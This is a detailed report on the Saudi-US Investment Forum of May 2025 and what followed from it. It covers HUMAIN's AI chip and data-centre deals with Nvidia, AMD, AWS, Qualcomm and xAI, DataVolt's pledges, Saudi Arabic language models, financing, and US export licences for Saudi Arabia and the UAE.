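# The Saudi-US Investment Forum of May 2025 and its AI chip and data-centre deals

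## The Riyadh forum and Saudi Arabia's plans for AI

The Saudi-US Investment Forum was a meeting of government officials, company heads and investors in Riyadh on 13 May 2025. It opened President Donald Trump's tour of Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. At the forum, American chip companies announced large AI deals with HUMAIN, a state company that Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman had launched the day before. DataVolt, a Saudi data-centre developer, pledged $20 billion for projects in the United States. The parties enlarged several of the deals at a separate forum in Washington in November 2025.

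The executives who joined Trump included Jensen Huang of Nvidia (the dominant designer of AI chips), Lisa Su of its rival AMD, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, according to *Saudi Arabia wants to build its post-oil future* (Goldman, 2025). The White House's guest list for that day's lunch with Saudi officials, reproduced in The Hill's *Here are the big business leaders at Trump-Saudi meeting*, has 32 names, including Ruth Porat of Google, Andy Jassy of Amazon, Arvind Krishna of IBM and Alex Karp of Palantir. The list may be wrong about at least one guest, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, as an aide said he was not in Riyadh. The attendees listed in a planning note seen by Reuters also included 15 Saudi ministers, the US Treasury and Commerce secretaries, and David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, according to GDN Online's *Musk invited to attend Riyadh investment forum*.

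Saudi Arabia wanted AI chips and foreign investment. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Goldman that the kingdom had lobbied steadily since Trump took office to come off the list of countries whose purchases of advanced AI chips the United States restricts. Despite its oil wealth, the kingdom also needs foreign money. The government aims to attract $100 billion of foreign direct investment a year by 2030, but in 2024 it attracted $20.7 billion, the least since 2020, according to *Trump and MBS tout $1 trillion pledge as details remain elusive* (Dlouhy, Lowenkron and colleagues, 2025). Trump had come to secure investment for the United States.

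### The $600 billion pledge

The crown prince had promised Trump $600 billion of investment in a phone call in January 2025, and Trump wanted $400 billion more. On the day of the forum, both leaders spoke of $1 trillion, but the White House announced $600 billion, and Dlouhy and colleagues noticed signs in the conference hall that put the deals at "over $300 billion".

The itemised list in The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic $600 Billion Investment Commitment* comes closest to the signs.

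| Item | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Arms and military services from US firms | 142.0 |
| Technology investment "in both countries" by Google, DataVolt, Oracle, Salesforce, AMD and Uber | 80.0 |
| DataVolt's data centres and energy infrastructure in the United States | 20.0 |
| Gas turbines and energy equipment from GE Vernova | 14.2 |
| Three investment funds (energy, aerospace and defence, sport) | 14.0 |
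| Shamekh IV Solutions, including a plant in Michigan for intravenous fluids | 5.8 |
| Boeing aircraft for the lessor AviLease | 4.8 |
| US engineering services for Saudi airports, parks and new districts | 2.0 |
| Total | 282.8 |

Arms make up half of that total, and technology makes up a little over a third, at $100 billion. The technology figure may be too high, because DataVolt appears in two of the lines. If its $20 billion is already included in the $80 billion, technology falls to $80 billion and the whole list to $262.8 billion. Either way, the named deals account for less than half of the $600 billion. The fact sheet describes its list as "just a few" of the deals, so others may exist.

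Only about $40 billion of the deals named in the fact sheet would plainly put Saudi money into American projects. That is the combined total, slightly rounded up, for DataVolt, the three funds and the intravenous-fluid company, and the funds promise only an emphasis on the United States. Another $163 billion is for arms, turbines, aircraft and engineering services that Saudi Arabia would buy from American firms, and the fact sheet calls the arms deals sales that the two governments "intend to complete". The $80 billion comes mostly from American companies and covers both countries, and the fact sheet gives no split between them.

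The pledge rose to "almost $1 trillion" when the crown prince visited Washington in November 2025. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Solidifies Economic and Defense Partnership* records the increase alongside an AI memorandum of understanding, but gives no breakdown of the new sum. A trillion dollars is roughly Saudi Arabia's annual economic output. The country's direct investment in the United States stood at $9.5 billion in 2023, according to the White House. At the time of the Riyadh forum, oil sold for about $62 a barrel, while Bloomberg Economics estimated that Saudi Arabia needed at least $96 to balance its budget, and the crown prince's building plans at home were likely to cost close to $2 trillion. It is hard to see where the money would come from, so the headline figure is a poor guide to the AI deals, which have to be examined individually.

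### The plan behind the deals

Those deals are part of Vision 2030, the programme that the crown prince launched in 2016 to make the economy less dependent on oil. AI became a formal part of the programme when the government founded the Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA) in 2019 and SDAIA published a national strategy for data and AI the following year. The strategy's targets for 2030 were a place among the top 15 countries in AI, some $20 billion of investment in the field and 20,000 trained specialists. SDAIA writes policy and has developed its own models. The Public Investment Fund (PIF), the sovereign wealth fund that the crown prince chairs, holds most of the capital.

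Few analysts thought the kingdom could match the United States or China in AI. Martin Makaryan of Johns Hopkins University told Goldman that Riyadh understands this and wants to lead the Middle East, above all in models that work in Arabic. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, said Riyadh also wants to make Saudi data centres so much a part of Silicon Valley's production that American companies, and eventually the American government, come to depend on them. Leber thinks Saudi officials believe what technology executives tell them about the returns and expect a large non-oil income.

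In exchange, Saudi Arabia can offer energy, land, state capital and quick government approval of sites. Electricity supply is the first limit on a large AI data centre, so the industry measures such sites in megawatts (MW) of capacity. AI chips, or GPUs, are processors that work by the thousand on a single model. A rack of 72 Nvidia GB300 chips draws roughly 130 to 140 kilowatts, or nearly 2 kilowatts a chip before cooling. HUMAIN's plan with Nvidia was for up to 500 MW over five years, with a first delivery of 18,000 chips. At about 2 kilowatts each, the first delivery needs some 36 MW, and the full 500 MW would run about 250,000 chips. A site may hold fewer chips than its capacity allows while its owner waits for deliveries.

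Buyers abroad can wait a long time for chips, because they may also need American permission. The United States controls exports of advanced AI chips because they have military uses, such as weapons design and cyber operations. Since late 2023, companies have needed a Commerce Department licence to send them to Saudi Arabia or the Emirates, partly because of fears that the chips could end up in China or that Chinese users could rent them over a network. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have added country-by-country limits, but it never came into force. The chip deals announced in Riyadh were therefore plans to buy, and shipment depended on licences that had not yet been granted.

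Saudi Arabia was spending on compute, the processing power that AI models need, before HUMAIN. In October 2024 the PIF and Google Cloud agreed to build an AI hub near Dammam, on the Gulf coast, and they have since valued the partnership at $10 billion. Two more agreements followed in February 2025 at LEAP, Riyadh's annual technology conference. Groq, a Californian company whose chips run finished models rather than train new ones, announced a Saudi commitment of $1.5 billion to expand its data centre in Dammam. DataVolt and NEOM, the state's new city on the Red Sea, agreed on a 1.5-gigawatt (GW) data-centre complex, with a first investment of $5 billion and an opening planned for 2028. By the time Trump arrived, the kingdom had several partners and sites but no single company in charge of them.

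### HUMAIN

The PIF created HUMAIN, an AI company, on 12 May 2025. According to the fund's press release, which OMalia (2025) distributed as *Saudi Arabia's PIF launches HUMAIN as global AI powerhouse* with a note about Trump's visit that week, HUMAIN would work across the whole AI business as "a unified operating company", chaired by the crown prince. It would run data centres, sell cloud services, develop models and build applications for industries such as energy, health care and finance. It would also bring together the kingdom's scattered data-centre projects and buy hardware for them. The PIF later moved an older firm it owned, the Saudi Company for Artificial Intelligence, into HUMAIN. Aramco, the state-controlled oil company, noted this move when it agreed preliminary terms for a stake in HUMAIN.

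That purchase closed on 1 November 2026. The PIF, which had owned all of HUMAIN, now holds 51% and Aramco 49%, so the company remains under Saudi state control for now. Aramco is contributing about $2.6 billion in cash during 2026, as well as computing and other digital assets, according to the joint press release in *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* (Abdel Azim, 2026). The release gives no value for those assets, so HUMAIN's worth can't be calculated from the cash alone. It repeats the company's goal of 3 GW of data-centre capacity by 2030, six times the capacity planned with Nvidia. HUMAIN is also preparing to sell shares to the public, but it had not set a date or size for the offering when *From launch to IPO* (Arab News, 2026) reviewed its first 16 months.

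### From ALLaM to HUMAIN Chat

HUMAIN's family of Arabic language models, called ALLaM, began at SDAIA as a pilot chat app in May 2023. IBM put a version on its watsonx platform a year later. *ALLaM* (2024), the technical paper, covers models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers whose count gives a rough measure of a model's size. SDAIA built on Llama 2, an openly available model from Meta, but also trained one 7-billion-parameter version from scratch. More than 400 experts and 160 government bodies helped to assemble the training text, according to *Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025). HUMAIN took over the name and the project in May 2025 and continued working with SDAIA, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN Chat goes live powered by ALLaM 34B LLM*.

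HUMAIN Chat, the company's first consumer product, launched in Saudi Arabia on 25 August 2025. It runs on ALLaM 34B, a 34-billion-parameter model that HUMAIN (2025) called the most advanced "Arabic-first" model in the world. Outsiders could check this claim only through the app, because the company had released neither the model's weights nor a programming interface. Nacar (2025), in *UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B*, entered 23 prompts five times each and had three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic grade the 115 answers out of 5. Average scores were high, at 4.92 for writing tasks and for mixtures of Arabic and English, 4.74 for modern standard Arabic (the formal written language), and 4.64 for reasoning. Dialects scored 4.21, the lowest average among the language tasks.

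These marks deserve some caution, partly because the set of prompts was small. The paper's separate breakdown by dialect gives about 3.8 for Egyptian and two Saudi dialects, 3.3 for Moroccan and 2.73 for Levantine, all well below the 4.21 average for dialects, and it does not explain the difference. The graders also gave full marks for fidelity to the Saudi and Egyptian dialects, yet Nacar describes the app answering a question in one Saudi dialect with an English weather report and a question in the other with a news bulletin in formal Arabic. The results show a fluent chatbot that tends to slip out of dialect, but they cannot support HUMAIN's claim to lead the world because the test included no rival models.

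A broader comparison, *HELM Arabic* (Mai, Taleb and Elhagry, 2025), came from Stanford University in December 2025. It tested many models on seven sets of Arabic tests, covering school exams, grammar, safety and other subjects. Open models made specially for Arabic, including ALLaM, did worse than general multilingual ones, and the best open model was Qwen3, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Mai and colleagues say age may explain the gap, because the newest family of models in the Arabic group dated from October 2024. That group also didn't include the closed 34-billion-parameter model. Even so, the result raised the question of whether Saudi Arabia, which had paid for its own Arabic models, would do better to adapt someone else's.

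On 3 September 2026 HUMAIN announced humain-m3, a model commissioned from the Chinese developer MiniMax and based on MiniMax's open model M3. According to Liu's *Saudi firm launches LLM based on Chinese AI model* (2026), it has 428 billion parameters and was trained further on more than a trillion tokens, or word fragments, of Arabic text. Only about 23 billion of the parameters are active for any one token, which lowers the cost of running it. In HUMAIN's own tests on seven public Arabic benchmarks, humain-m3 averaged 89.37%, narrowly ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 87.34% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 87.30%, as reported in Wallstreetcn's *MiniMax M3“入籍”沙特，中国开源模型拿下“国家级大客户”* (2026). The original M3 scored about nine points lower than humain-m3, so the lead over the American models comes entirely from the added Arabic training.

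The Chinese article attributes the choice to speed. Saudi Arabia has money and energy, but gathering experienced model-builders takes years, whereas humain-m3 was ready three months after M3 came out. The choice is awkward for Washington, which welcomed the Riyadh deals partly to keep the kingdom away from Chinese technology. Al-Monitor's *Saudi Arabia taps China’s MiniMax for Arabic AI model* (2026) presents the choice as a sign that Saudi Arabia is deepening its AI ties with China while it pursues the large American partnerships. HUMAIN and the French developer Mistral also plan to build models that are strong in Arabic, in a collaboration worth hundreds of millions of euros.

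## The HUMAIN and DataVolt deals: what was promised and what has been built

HUMAIN's chief executive, Tareq Amin, said in an interview for Martin's *The 'Switzerland' of AI* (2026) that the company used about 4,000 AI chips to create ALLaM. The deals it announced during the Riyadh forum were for hundreds of thousands of chips. Most of these deals were plans or statements of intent, and by December 2026 HUMAIN was running only a small part of what it had announced.

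### HUMAIN's deals in Riyadh

The Nvidia deal had the clearest first step, a supercomputer built from the first 18,000 GB300 chips. Nvidia (2025) described the full 500 MW only as "a projected capacity". The companies announced no price or delivery dates, and Nvidia reminded investors that such plans "are not guarantees of future performance". Chips arrived that December, so HUMAIN must have placed a firm order, but the companies do not appear to have published its size.

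AMD and HUMAIN said they would invest up to $10 billion to install 500 MW of computing centres in Saudi Arabia and the United States over five years. HUMAIN would handle the buildings, power and fibre links, and AMD the chips and software. They expected "multi-exaflop capacity" by early 2026, according to AMD (2025). An exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second, and roughly a thousand modern AI chips can deliver several exaflops, so the first step was modest. Bisnow's *Saudi Firms Pledge More Than $20B In Data Center Projects Across U.S* points out that neither company said how much of the 500 MW would be in the United States.

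Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, planned with HUMAIN to invest more than $5 billion in an "AI Zone", a site in Saudi Arabia with its own AWS servers and AI chips. AWS separately plans to spend $5.3 billion on an ordinary cloud region in the kingdom, which was due to open in December 2026, according to MEA Tech Watch's *AWS Saudi Arabia cloud region to launch in December 2026*. Oracle also promised at least $14 billion over ten years for Saudi cloud and AI services, but this had no connection with HUMAIN, as Combs notes in *Nvidia, AWS and AMD announce Humain AI partnerships on Trump's Saudi visit*.

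Qualcomm, a chip designer best known for phone processors, seems to have signed only a memorandum of understanding, according to an anonymous web page, *HUMAIN AI infrastructure*. Such a memorandum usually commits neither side to buy or sell anything. The deal became more specific in October 2025, when Qualcomm chose HUMAIN as the first customer for its new AI chips, according to Semafor's *Saudi Arabia’s HUMAIN sharpens AI playbook*. Fortune (2025) reported that HUMAIN was to install 200 MW of them, starting in 2026.

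### DataVolt's two $20 billion deals

DataVolt left the forum with two deals of $20 billion each. In one, it pledged to build data centres and energy infrastructure in the United States, where it had no projects. Neither DataVolt nor the Trump administration gave a size or location for these projects. In the other, DataVolt planned to buy servers from Supermicro, a manufacturer in San Jose, California.

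DataVolt and Supermicro described their server deal differently. In a press release carried by AIwire, *DataVolt Partners with Supermicro for AI Data Center Expansion* (2025), DataVolt announced a "multi-year partnership agreement" for Supermicro to supply DataVolt's campuses in both countries. Two days later, Supermicro (2025) told its investors that it had signed a memorandum for campuses "initially in the Kingdom of Saudi Arabia". The memorandum was not binding, and the companies still had to negotiate the contracts. The $20 billion was Supermicro's estimate of the products' minimum market value.

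As of December 2026, DataVolt does not appear to have disclosed any American site or spending. When it began building at NEOM in August 2026, the announcement described its other projects as being in Saudi Arabia and Central Asia. DataVolt may be negotiating in private, but its pledge is very large for a company founded in 2023, and four times the first investment it agreed to make at NEOM. The pledge is also half of the Saudi money clearly designated for American projects on the White House's list.

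### The Washington forum

HUMAIN and its partners enlarged their plans on 19 November 2025, at the US-Saudi Investment Forum in Washington. HUMAIN (2025) announced that it would install up to 600,000 Nvidia chips over three years. Some would go to the United States, in HUMAIN's first expansion there, through a partnership with the American data-centre company Global AI. HUMAIN did not say how many chips would go to the United States or where they would be installed.

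HUMAIN also agreed with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, to build a data centre of at least 500 MW in Saudi Arabia. This was a framework agreement, and the companies did not reveal the location, according to Middle East AI News' *xAI to build 500MW Saudi AI data centre with HUMAIN*. Musk said the first phase would be 50 MW, according to Argaam's *xAI, NVIDIA, HUMAIN to build 500- MW data center in Saudi Arabia* (2025). That phase may already have been part of the May plans. HUMAIN named xAI as its partner for the original 18,000 Nvidia chips, and Amin had earlier told the Financial Times that those chips would fill a 50 MW data centre, according to EnterpriseAM.

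AWS and HUMAIN said the AI Zone, now planned for Riyadh, would have up to 150,000 chips. HUMAIN described them all as Nvidia GPUs, but Amazon's *AWS and HUMAIN expand partnership with NVIDIA AI infrastructure* (2025) uses the broader term "AI accelerators", and the plans included AWS's own Trainium chips. MEED's *AWS and Humain plan Riyadh AI zone* reports that the chips were part of the $5 billion plan from May, so the money was not new.

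AMD, HUMAIN and the network-equipment maker Cisco agreed to form a joint venture to install up to 1 GW by 2030. It was supposed to start with 100 MW in 2026, according to Hundt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) in *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026*.

Adding these figures together would probably count some chips more than once, because Nvidia is to supply the chips for xAI's site and many of those for AWS.

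### What has arrived

| Partner | Promise | Progress by December 2026 | Next planned step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | May 2025: 18,000 GB300 chips first, up to 500 MW in five years. November 2025: up to 600,000 chips in three years, some in the US | First shipment in December 2025; cloud service live by September 2026; size not published | About 35 MW by mid-2027; an expansion of up to 84 MW, announced in October 2026 |
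| AMD | May 2025: 500 MW in five years for up to $10 billion. November 2025: up to 1 GW by 2030, with Cisco | Systems live in August 2026; size not published | Up to 250 MW, from 2027 |
| AWS | May 2025: AI Zone of more than $5 billion. November 2025: up to 150,000 chips | No opening announced | Up to 50 MW by 2028 |
| Qualcomm | October 2025: 200 MW from 2026 | Unclear | Unclear |
| xAI | November 2025: site of at least 500 MW | No location announced | First phase of 50 MW, no date |
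| DataVolt in the US | May 2025: $20 billion | No site or spending announced | None announced |
| DataVolt and HUMAIN at NEOM | August 2026: 100 MW of a planned 1.5 GW campus | Construction under way | First 100 MW in 2028 |

The first Nvidia chips reached HUMAIN in the last days of 2025, a month after the US government licensed sales to the company. Amin wanted them running before the new year, according to Saudi Gazette's *HUMAIN receives first shipment of latest NVIDIA AI chips* (2025), but did not say how many there were. HUMAIN launched its Nvidia cloud at the LEAP conference around the start of September 2026. The Saudi Ministry of Commerce was among the first customers, using it for inspections, fraud detection and business registration, according to Middle East AI News. The service runs on HGX B300 systems, which are smaller servers of the same generation as the GB300. HUMAIN does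 not seem to have announced that the original 18,000-chip GB300 supercomputer is complete.

AMD's systems went live at about the same time, and HUMAIN rents them to customers in Saudi Arabia and abroad. AMD (2026) did not give the installation's size or mention the 100 MW that the joint venture was supposed to start with in 2026. It expects capacity from the next phase to start coming online in the second half of 2027, and still expects 1 GW by 2030.

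The AI Zone may have shrunk. The Saudi communications ministry says AWS will make up to 50 MW available there by 2028 (MCIT, *AWS to Launch First Cloud Infrastructure Region in Saudi Arabia in December*, 2026). That is far too little power for 150,000 of Nvidia's current chips. However, AWS has not publicly dropped the 150,000 figure and could add capacity later.

### Converting chips into megawatts

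Some of the deals are stated in chips and others in megawatts, but HUMAIN's latest expansion plan allows a rough conversion. In October 2026, HUMAIN planned to add 14 MW of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the GB300, followed by 70 MW of the newer Vera Rubin generation. The 14 MW would hold about 6,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). That works out to 2.33 kilowatts per chip, slightly more than a GB300 draws before cooling.

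At this ratio, the first 18,000 chips need 42 MW, and 500 MW would power about 214,000 chips. Amin's figure of 50 MW for the first 18,000 chips would put the number that 500 MW could power at 180,000. The 600,000 chips announced in Washington would need 1.4 GW, and more if many of them are Vera Rubin chips. HUMAIN expects its 70 MW to power about 21,000 Vera Rubin chips, or 3.3 kW each.

HUMAIN has not published its current capacity, so the best comparison is with the 35 MW it plans for its Nvidia cloud, which would power about 15,000 Blackwell chips. Two years after the forum, HUMAIN's own cloud would still be smaller than the first delivery announced there, and would have 7% of the planned 500 MW.

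The October expansion looks larger, at about 27,000 chips, but it probably overlaps with the cloud plan. HUMAIN Cloud is to get 20 MW of the Vera Rubin chips, which with the 14 MW of Blackwell chips makes 34 MW, almost exactly the cloud's target. The other 50 MW, with a target date of June 2027, is for an American customer. The amount matches the first phase of xAI's site, but HUMAIN has not named the customer. Both Vera Rubin projects still depend on final agreements. If everything arrives on time, the expansion will amount to 17% of the 500 MW and less than 5% of the 600,000 chips.

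### Amin's targets

Amin wanted HUMAIN to have 1.9 GW of capacity by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034, and to list its shares in Riyadh and New York by 2029. In September 2026, the company said it was keeping to this timetable despite the US-Iran war (Hancock, 2026, *Saudi's Humain turns to outside investment*). By November it had raised its 2030 goal to 3 GW.

HUMAIN would have to build much faster than Saudi Arabia ever has. The whole country's data-centre capacity grew from 68 MW in 2021 to 467 MW in early 2026, roughly 90 MW a year. Starting from very little, HUMAIN alone would need to add about 475 MW a year from 2027 to reach 1.9 GW by the end of 2030, and 750 MW a year to reach 3 GW.

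The projects HUMAIN has made public could come close to the lower target, but only if nearly all of them go ahead. Al Moammar Information Systems, a Saudi IT company, has a contract worth about $2.3 billion for 250 MW of data centres. NEOM accounts for another 100 MW. In October 2026 HUMAIN was inviting bids to build a 100 MW site in Riyadh for about $1 billion, according to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026). HUMAIN also has a $3 billion agreement with AirTrunk, a data-centre developer backed by the investment firm Blackstone, which would pay for some 250 MW at normal building costs. Together these projects come to about 700 MW, if none of them overlap. Al Moammar's project could grow to 1 GW and the Riyadh site to 200 MW, and xAI's site would add 500 MW, bringing the total to around 2 GW. Reaching 3 GW would take projects that HUMAIN has not yet announced.

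### Land, power and water

Land is unlikely to hold HUMAIN back, because it has more than 200 plots for possible data centres. Amin told Martin that he wasn't worried about the electricity grid either. The state is financing grid connections early. Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reported that the National Infrastructure Fund (Infra) agreed in November 2026 to lend HUMAIN up to $667 million for chips and power infrastructure. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), the larger share, up to $373 million, is for substations, power lines and connections that could serve 1 GW of computing. The rest, up to $293 million, would buy chips for only about 25 MW.

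A 1 GW connection would cover just over half of the 1.9 GW target, or a third of the newer target. Cooling adds to the demand. Infra asks the projects it finances to aim for a power usage effectiveness of 1.4 or better, which means a site draws at most 1.4 MW for every megawatt its computers use. At that limit, 1.9 GW of computing would need almost 2.7 GW of electricity. The loan pays for the wires, so someone else must provide the power stations.

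Water use is harder to assess because HUMAIN and its partners do not seem to have published any figures for it, a serious gap in plans for a desert country. NEOM's *HUMAIN partners with DataVolt to jointly develop 100MW* (2026) promises "innovative cooling technologies" without describing them. Supermicro offered DataVolt liquid cooling that it said could cut power costs by up to 40%, but that saving does not determine how much water a site uses.

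### Customers and money

Amin told Martin that customers set the pace, because HUMAIN sells all its capacity before installing it and lenders want to know who the buyers are before they finance more. Infra requires that customers have signed up for at least half of a project, or be in advanced talks to do so, by the time the financing closes. HUMAIN says customers already use more than 90% of the Nvidia cloud, which is encouraging, though a small cluster is much easier to fill than a gigawatt.

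There is still little evidence of large outside demand. The first customer for the NEOM site is Nebius, a Dutch cloud company, which has signed a preliminary agreement for up to 50 MW. Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026) gives the last quarter of 2027 as the start of operations, earlier than NEOM's own date of 2028. HUMAIN is also using investment to create demand. It put $3 billion into xAI, its largest prospective customer, and plans a venture fund of at least $10 billion that will back only companies willing to use Saudi data centres or employ people in the kingdom. Mohammed Soliman of McLarty Associates, an advisory firm, described the fund to Hancock as "industrial policy in a venture wrapper". Because these customers would be partly spending HUMAIN's own money, their business is weaker evidence that the sites can compete on price.

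Amin put the usual cost of a data centre at $11–12 million per megawatt, or $33–36 billion for 3 GW. This probably excludes chips, since he explained that large cloud companies buy their own. Infra's loan for chips works out at almost $12 million per megawatt, and AMD's original deal came to $20 million per megawatt in total. At those rates, 3 GW with chips would cost $60–70 billion, though customers would pay for part of it.

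HUMAIN can't expect the PIF to cover this. The PIF is short of cash and has pressed its companies to rely less on state money, according to Semafor's *HUMAIN prepares to go public* (2026). The PIF also wrote down the value of its largest building projects by $8 billion in 2025. Amin wants outsiders to provide 70% of HUMAIN's financing and its shareholders 30%, and says he is getting close. Blackstone has committed $3 billion, and HUMAIN is trying to raise a $2.5 billion fund for the Al Moammar sites. With Aramco's $2.6 billion in cash and the full Infra loans, these would total a little under $9 billion, about a quarter of the cost of building 3 GW, excluding chips.

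### The war and the share listing

The war with Iran, which began in February 2026, has made Gulf data centres a riskier investment. In early March, drones hit two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another strike damaged one in Bahrain. AWS had to move its customers' work to other regions and expected a long recovery. Bahrain is just across the water from Dammam, where Saudi Arabia has been concentrating some of its AI projects, while NEOM is on the opposite coast, farther from Iran. Foreign investors are still lending to Saudi Arabia. The government's first foreign bond sale since the war began raised $3.25 billion in September and drew orders for about $16.5 billion, according to Hancock's *Saudi’s Humain is planning an IPO and a $2.5 billion fund* (2026).

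Raising money on the stock market has been harder. Several Saudi companies have withdrawn planned listings, including a contractor that had hoped to raise up to $800 million. Kurt Davis Jr of the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal told Hancock that HUMAIN would also be listing in the middle of construction, with most of its spending still ahead. Young companies in Riyadh generally have to show a record of profits before they can list. Unless HUMAIN becomes profitable while it is still building, it will probably need a waiver from the regulator to meet Amin's date of 2029.

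## Export rules and licences for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that issues export licences for AI chips, has changed its rules several times since January 2025. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) started in the same position, but the UAE now has much easier access to American chips.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

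In its last week in office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, formally BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which sorted countries into three tiers. The first tier, the United States and 18 close allies, could buy chips almost freely. The third tier, Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia, could buy practically none. All other countries, including Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Qatar, were in the second tier, and each faced a national cap on chip purchases.

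BIS set the caps in total processing performance (TPP), a measure of chip speed. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Chips run faster on shorter numbers, so BIS uses whichever length gives the highest TPP. Verda's *NVIDIA B300 vs B200* lists Nvidia's B300 at 14,000 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 56,000. The GB300 chips in HUMAIN's first order use a version of the same processor and have about the same TPP.

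The cap for each second-tier country was 790 million TPP through 2027, or roughly 50,000 high-end chips of the time, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. A government could double its cap by giving Washington certain assurances. The basic cap equals only about 14,000 B300s, so HUMAIN's first 18,000 chips would have exceeded it.

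A large buyer that met strict security conditions could get around the cap by applying for its own allowance, which would have grown to about 320,000 of the older chips, equivalent to about 90,000 B300s, by the end of 2027. American cloud companies could also get a general authorisation, but could place no more than 7% of their AI computing power in any one second-tier country. The rule would therefore have allowed big data centres in the Gulf while keeping most of the industry's capacity in the United States and allied countries.

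Companies were due to start complying with the rule on 15 May 2025. On 13 May, as the Riyadh forum opened, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The same day, it warned companies around the world that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips risked breaking American export law.

The announcement removed the planned caps but kept the late-2023 licence requirement in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), so Nvidia still couldn't ship to HUMAIN without a licence. That requirement covers several groups of countries, including D:4, BIS's group for countries that raise missile technology concerns. Saudi Arabia and the UAE were both in D:4.

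### The deals in Abu Dhabi and Doha

Two days after the Riyadh forum, Trump and the Emirati president, Mohamed bin Zayed, unveiled plans for a 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, would build it, and American companies would run much of the capacity. The first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, was for OpenAI and Oracle, and its first 200 MW was planned for 2026.

Reuters reported during the trip that the two governments had also drafted an agreement to let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. G42 would get a fifth of them, and American companies with data centres in the country would get the rest. At 2.33 kilowatts a chip, the ratio in HUMAIN's latest expansion plan, 5 GW would power about 2.1 million chips, or a little over four years of the reported quota. If all the chips were B300s, the UAE's basic cap under the Diffusion Rule would have covered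 about 3% of one year's quota.

No comparable quota for Saudi Arabia is publicly known. The Emirati agreement also tied the chips more closely to investment in the United States. The UAE promised to match its own data centres with investment in American ones, and *Major US boost for UAE* (Ata, 2026) reports that it has since reaffirmed that commitment. Saudi Arabia's $600 billion pledge was larger than anything the UAE would spend on matching data centres, but it didn't link the number of chips to a particular investment.

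AI played little part in Trump's stop in Doha, between Riyadh and Abu Dhabi. The largest deal was Qatar Airways' order for up to 210 Boeing aircraft, and the main technology deal was a joint venture in quantum computing worth up to $1 billion. Qatar began competing in AI in December 2025, when its new state company Qai and the Canadian investor Brookfield announced a $20 billion plan for AI infrastructure.

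### The Saudi-Emirati contest

Saudi Arabia and the UAE both want to host American companies' AI business for the Middle East, Africa and South Asia. The UAE started earlier. It appointed a minister for AI in 2017, the AI company G42 was founded in 2018, and a state research institute released Falcon, a well-regarded open language model, in 2023. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024. When the Saudi crown prince launched HUMAIN, G42 already had seven years' experience and a close partnership with Microsoft.

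Saudi Arabia has more land than the UAE and about three times as many people, which makes it the larger market for AI services. It has also used government contracts to draw companies away from Dubai. Since 2024, foreign companies have generally needed a regional headquarters in the kingdom to win state business.

The two countries are competing partly for the same customers, since AWS and xAI have plans in both. Their rivalry has also become more bitter. In December 2025 Saudi Arabia bombed what it said was a shipment of Emirati weapons in the Yemeni port of Mukalla, and the UAE then withdrew its remaining forces from Yemen. The US government can influence the outcome of the competition because neither country can buy enough advanced chips elsewhere.

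### The licences of November 2025

American companies received the first large licences for the Gulf. Microsoft said it had obtained licences in September 2025 to send more Nvidia chips to its own data centres in the UAE. G42 and HUMAIN did not receive theirs until 19 November, the day of the Washington forum.

That day Commerce allowed G42 and HUMAIN to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. The department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* is slightly ambiguous, but it is usually read as meaning 35,000 for each company. The approvals required both companies to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which Commerce did not describe. It said BIS was discussing them with the companies and would monitor compliance. Licence terms are normally confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how often HUMAIN must report, whether American inspectors may visit its sites or which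 customers it must refuse.

HUMAIN's approval covers 35,000 chips, almost twice the 18,000 in its first planned delivery but less than 6% of the 600,000 it announced the same day. At 2.33 kilowatts each, they would draw about 82 megawatts. Chips that HUMAIN installs in the United States need no export licence, but even if half of the 600,000 went there, the approval would cover only about 12% of the rest.

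HUMAIN may already need another licence. The original 18,000 chips and the 27,000 in its October 2026 expansion plan total 45,000, unless the two figures overlap. The licence limit is measured in GB300 equivalents, so each of the faster Vera Rubin chips in the plan would probably count as more than one. HUMAIN's AMD chips may also count towards the limit. Commerce does not appear to have announced a larger approval, though it could have granted one privately.

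G42's approval was also small compared with its plans, covering about a third of its reported share of one year's quota. The administration had approved enough chips for each company's first large site and kept control over further exports.

### Saudi ties to Chinese technology

The Commerce Department had reason to be cautious, because Saudi Arabia buys technology from both the United States and China. Alibaba's cloud business has operated data centres in Riyadh since 2022 through a joint venture with the Saudi telecoms group stc, and Huawei opened its own cloud region there in 2023. An Aramco venture fund invested in the Chinese AI developer Zhipu in 2024. In early 2025 Aramco said it was running a model from another Chinese developer, DeepSeek, in its data centre in Dammam.

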